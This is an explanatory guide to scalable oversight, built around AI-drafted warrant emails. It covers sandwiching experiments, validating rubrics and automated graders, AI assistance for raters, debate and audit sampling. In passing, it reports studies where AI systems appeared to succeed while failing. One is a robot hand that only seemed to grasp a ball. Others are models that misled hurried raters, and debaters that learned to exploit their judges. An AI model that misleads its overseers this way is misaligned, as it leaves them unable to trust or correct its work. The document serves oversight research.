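Even when lawyers can explain what makes a warrant email safe to send, they can't read every email. If the system writes 1,000 a week, people without legal training or an automated grader will have to judge most of them. The developer can give these graders a written standard, or an AI assistant that points out possible faults. Either way, the developer has to find out how often their verdicts match a lawyer's.

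### Measuring how much expertise gets through

In a sandwiching test, non-experts supervise a model that is better at the task than they are but worse than experts, hence the name. The experts take no part until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did. The non-experts therefore face the same difficulty as people supervising a model that nobody can check, but the researchers can still find out who was right.

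The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which Ye and Benton also used:

gap recovered = (assisted non-experts − unassisted non-experts) / (experts − unassisted non-experts)

Suppose unassisted lay readers judge 50% of warrant emails correctly, lawyers judge 80% correctly, and lay readers with an assistant reach 65%. The assistant has added 15 of the 30 points that separate lay readers from lawyers, so it has recovered half the gap.

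That half is a rough estimate. If the 65% comes from 100 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 74%, so the share recovered could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, even if the other two figures were exact. The measure is nearly useless when the gap is small. For example, if lay readers start at 77%, one more correct verdict in 100 counts as a third of the gap.

The formula also leaves out how accurate the assistant is alone. If its own verdicts are right 75% of the time, lay readers who copied them would recover 83% of the gap, and the readers who reached 65% would have done better to copy them too. A developer should therefore report the accuracy of non-experts alone, the assistant alone, the two together, and experts.

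### Giving the rubric to someone else

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tested what happens when someone applies a rubric they didn't help make. They held workshops with 27 people who knew certain objects from experience. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, and the rest came from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed photographs and AI-generated images of six objects and explained what made each picture acceptable or wrong. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

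The researcher who had run the workshops then applied each rubric to 50 new AI-generated images. A co-author who hadn't worked with the participants applied the same rubrics, and so did GPT-4o. The table shows how often their final verdicts matched the workshop researcher's. The last column, calculated from the first, shows how often someone would have matched by rejecting every image.

| Object | Images the workshop researcher passed | Co-author's agreement | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
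|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Most of the agreement figures are high, but high agreement means little when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as with the 100 safety labels. The last column shows the agreement that rejecting every image would achieve. The co-author did better than this on four objects, by two to five images out of 50, and slightly worse on the notetaker. GPT-4o did better only on the guide cane.

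The disagreements on single criteria are more informative. One criterion required the cane to have "sections that are a white color", and one reader took the plural to mean at least two. Better wording would fix that. Another prohibited heavy embellishment on the saree. The workshop researcher remembered that participants had accepted a woven pattern in the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The co-author had only the written sentence, read it as a ban on all embellishment, and agreed with the researcher on just 58% of images.

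Yet the two agreed on 94% of final verdicts for the saree, presumably because most of the images failed for other reasons. As image models improve and those other faults disappear, the misunderstanding will start to affect more verdicts. A developer who had checked only the final labels would not anticipate this.

The same could happen with the warrant rubric. A lay rater looks for a statement that the warrant ends when the sale closes. One draft says the warrant "falls away on completion", which a lawyer would pass and a lay rater might fail. Another says it ends "when the company agrees to a sale", which sounds right but is wrong, because the buyer has already signed and the warrant still exists. Johnson and colleagues suggest an annotation guide with example images and advice on borderline cases. For the warrant, a rater would learn more from these two drafts and the lawyer's reasons than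 from a longer definition.

The study is small and exploratory. The second annotators were researchers who took detailed notes and later discussed their differences, so hired raters working quickly would probably do worse. A developer could test the warrant rubric by giving it to two people who have never spoken to its author and asking them to note every point where they had to guess.

### Validating an automated grader

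An automated grader needs the same test, on expert judgements that weren't used to build it. Johnson's team found that the workshop researchers' rubric verdicts matched the participants' majority view on more than 80% of the workshop images. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics came from the participants' comments on those same images, which made a good match likely. For the warrant emails, the developer should set aside entire warrants, with all their drafts, before anyone writes the grader's instructions.

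At least two lawyers should judge each of these emails separately, because the grader's agreement with a lawyer means little until the developer knows how often lawyers agree with each other. Suppose each lawyer is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A grader that agrees with each lawyer on 82% of emails could therefore be as accurate as a lawyer. A perfect grader would agree with each of them on only 90%, so a developer who insisted on 95% agreement would reject it. A grader that reached 95% with one lawyer would have to repeat some of that lawyer's mistakes. The GDPval grader seems to do fairly well by this comparison, since it agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

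The calculation fails if lawyers and grader share a blind spot, which planted errors can reveal.

The developer should also count the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails separately. For the board game, GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 90% of the images the researcher had failed but on only 22% of those the researcher had passed. But for five of the six objects, it passed too many images overall. With warrant emails, a client may lose the shares if the grader wrongly passes one, whereas a wrong fail wastes a lawyer's time.

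The grader handled some criteria in the rubric much better than others. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 98% of images about whether the cane had white sections, but on 39% about whether the braille formed valid cells. It judged the braille valid in 66% of images, compared with 10% for the researcher. Many of the criteria it graded poorly were very important to participants. A developer could use the grader for the criteria it handles well and have a person grade the rest.

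The developer has to validate a grader in the format it will use in practice, since JudgmentBench's graders were much better at comparing drafts than at scoring them. Ye and Benton found that the validation no longer holds once a model trains against the grader's scores, so the developer will then need fresh expert judgements of the model's new outputs.

### Letting the AI system help the rater

A rubric covers only what its author thought to include, whereas an AI assistant can respond to the particular email. It might answer the rater's questions, list claims to check, or, as McAleese and colleagues proposed in 2024, act as a critic that points out possible faults.

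In an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who discussed difficult questions with a chatbot answered more of them correctly than either the people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may simply have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the others, though harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. Combining two sets of knowledge this way is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to judge an argument, and it stops working when the rater has no knowledge that the model lacks.

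Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which the rater's own knowledge would be little help. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually right but not always. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

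The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the chatbot, while the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. If experts would have answered everything correctly, using the chatbot closed about 36% of the gap between unaided participants and experts, and copying its answers would have closed 44%.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what the participants' own judgement contributed. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. But to average 71% overall, they must have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they introduced more errors than they removed. In 40 of the 72 cases, participants questioned the chatbot well: they caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had simply changed its answer by the time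 they asked.

More time and better sources didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

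After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some of them stood to earn $15 for each correct answer, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Recchia and colleagues think people looked for support for the answer they had already seen. A lay reader could easily do the same with the polished warrant email. If they search the warrant for "30 June 2029", they will find that date and trust the wrong answer more than before.

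Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to about 90%, and the best two beat all 106 assisted participants. The group is too small to prove much, and people weren't assigned to it at random. But the wider spread fits the idea that seeing the AI's answer moved everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's, including that of good researchers.

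### Dividing the work instead

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. This suggests identifying the cases where people are still more accurate and giving them only those cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and automated fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Their automated grader could search the web and was more accurate overall than a typical human rater. Using its verdicts when it was confident, and human verdicts when it wasn't, worked better than relying on either alone. They then tested ten kinds of AI assistance on the cases left for people. They warn that the kind that helps most across the whole dataset may not help most on those cases.

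*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that any such scheme requires people and AI to make different errors and the developer to have some way to exploit the difference. Confidence can be used for this only if the grader tends to have low confidence when it's wrong. If it misreads the expiry clause with high confidence, no person will check the wrong date.

The developer should test an assistant against the same people working without one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has a good design for this. Participants reviewed court cases in separate rooms, one group with an AI assistant and one without, and neither group knew about the other's conditions. Both had the same files and ten minutes per case. However, when time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would be dangerous in the warrant example. An email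 that a rater didn't finish checking should count as unchecked.

### Debate between two models

A single assistant can mislead a rater unchallenged. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. For the warrant email, one model would defend 30 June 2029 and the other would point out the words "whichever comes first". A lay judge who would have missed those words could then see that they matter.

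Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, often the wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did better in 2023 when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in that setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. That year, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks and found that debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text.

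Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Real systems are usually right more often. In a fairer version, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over this version, although it helped when the model's preferred answer was wrong. In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had outperformed this version with human judges and a modern frontier model.

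Recent results with human judges favour debate over ordinary consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. Carro and colleagues then tested debate without any hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human judges each assessed one case. They had no expertise in the subjects, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

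| What the judges experienced | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a majority vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains for ordinary debate and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. The voting results come from reanalysing judgements that people had already made.

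Debate helped people but left them far short of expert accuracy. Assuming an expert would have answered every question correctly, debate closed about 28% of the gap to expert accuracy and weighted voting closed about 36%. The group that saw debates also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. The experiment leaves the question about fairer opponents open, because its consultants again argued for assigned answers.

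Language models made less reliable judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore has to validate that particular model as a debate judge.

### Help that persuades without informing

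An argument can persuade a rater without making the rater's verdict more accurate. This is the most serious objection to AI assistance, and training can make the problem worse. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, so the viewers approved and rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or competence into thinking that the models had answered questions and written programs better than they had.

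This can happen without anyone intending it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI-generated safety research, but an invented example shows how the same thing could happen with emails. Suppose that, of every 100 emails, 10 contain a wrong name and another 10 misread a clause. Lay raters catch 90% of the wrong names and 20% of the misread clauses, or 11 of the 20 errors. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often raters catch it, 1 wrong name and 8 misread clauses remain. The emails now contain 9 errors instead of 20, but raters catch only about 28% of the remaining errors, down from 55%, and nearly all of them are misread clauses, which are the dangerous kind.

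Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants, and so became less accurate. In the COVID-19 study, accuracy among judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with them.

One approach is to give the rater opposing arguments, as debate does. Half of the people in Recchia's first study read a short argument for each answer before they talked to the chatbot. The conversation then multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other half. In an exploratory analysis, those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, but the method is still worthwhile if wrong approvals do far more harm than wrong rejections.

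Opposing arguments protect the rater only if arguing for the truth gives a debater some advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda that in human trials in 2020, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Newer debate rules are meant to prevent this, but nobody had tested them with people when AISI wrote the agenda. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 experiments with mixed results. Debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward in one experiment, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

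A second reply is to ask for evidence that the rater can check, though how well this works depends on the question. A rater who checks whether 30 June 2029 appears in the warrant will confirm the wrong answer, while one who checks whether anything in the warrant ends it before that date will be led to the sale clause. The assistant should therefore quote the words that would prove its answer wrong if an opponent's reading of them were correct, and the screen should show those words in the original document.

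The third response is to have experts check a sample of the assisted verdicts. The other two reduce errors, but only someone who knows the right answer can measure how many remain.

### Where human supervision runs out

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at AISI, lists five general bottlenecks in human supervision. The examples below apply them to the warrant emails.

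| Bottleneck | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A tidy layout makes the wrong date more believable |
| Plural and contested values | Lawyers differ on how blunt an email to a nervous client should be |
| Limited attention and throughput | The fortieth email of the day gets less care than the first |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A rater can't easily picture what the client would have done with a different email |
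| Expertise-limited verification | A lay reader sees the sale clause and doesn't realise that it decides the date |

Assistance mainly helps with the last of these, and it can make the others worse. Recchia and colleagues suspect that their list of research questions divided people's attention. Debate doubles the amount raters have to read. And if raters disagree because they hold different values, a persuasive assistant may get them to agree without resolving that difference.

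Voudouris and colleagues conclude that developers must amplify human judgement to keep it reliable as AI systems do more work, including more that is beyond unaided human expertise. It is unknown whether any method can keep up with these systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

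### Auditing the verdicts

Suppose assisted lay raters judge 1,000 warrant emails in a week. They approve 700 with confidence, approve 200 with doubts and reject 100. (All the counts in this example are invented.)

1. **Send the doubtful approvals to a lawyer, and audit the confident ones.** The 700 confident approvals would otherwise go to clients without any lawyer reading them. Confidence is a useful signal but a weak guarantee. Among Carro's judges, 61.3% were right overall, and 75.0% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong.

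2. **Choose the error rate that would be unacceptable, then the sample size.** If a share p of the approvals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. The developer picks n so that this chance is no more than 5%. The costs below assume ten minutes per email and $300 an hour.

| Error rate to rule out | Emails to check, if none turns out to be wrong | Lawyer's time | Cost |
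|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 10 hours | $2,950 |
| 2% | 149 | about 25 hours | $7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | about 50 hours | $14,950 |

With even one error, the sample no longer rules out the chosen rate. The developer can allow for one error by planning in advance to check more emails, 93 instead of 59 for the 5% row. Adding emails until the result looks acceptable isn't valid.

3. **Draw the sample at random and hide the earlier verdicts.** The lawyer should see the email and the warrant, but not the rater's approval or the assistant's explanation. Recchia and colleagues warn that merely knowing what a model has claimed can bias the person checking it, and lawyers may not be immune. If the developer also wants to look at unusual warrants, those emails should form a separate sample, because they would distort the estimated error rate.

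4. **Check the auditor too.** AISI points out that people struggle to stay attentive when almost everything they review is fine. The developer can mix in some emails with planted errors and count how many the lawyer finds. If the lawyer finds nine in ten, a clean sample of 149 rules out an error rate of about 2.2%, not 2%. A second lawyer should reread some of the sample, since two lawyers who often disagree have no common standard to pass on.

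5. **Look at a few rejections.** Twenty or thirty are enough to show whether raters are throwing out large numbers of good emails. A group that rejects everything unfamiliar will pass an audit of its approvals and be of no use to the firm.

6. **Decide in advance what sends the work back.** If the lawyer finds 3 wrong approvals among the 149, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. What the errors have in common matters as much as their number. If all three involve warrants that end on a sale, those warrants should go to lawyers while the raters keep the rest. If the errors have nothing in common, the lawyers should take back all the approvals until the raters or the grader pass a new test on fresh emails.

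After some changes, the developer should return the work to lawyers without waiting for an audit to fail. A new version of the email system may make errors that the raters have never seen, and a new type of warrant may contain clauses that the rubric doesn't mention. The developer should also return the work to lawyers if raters start approving more emails while the lawyer's audits find at least as many errors as before, because the emails may have become more convincing without becoming more accurate.
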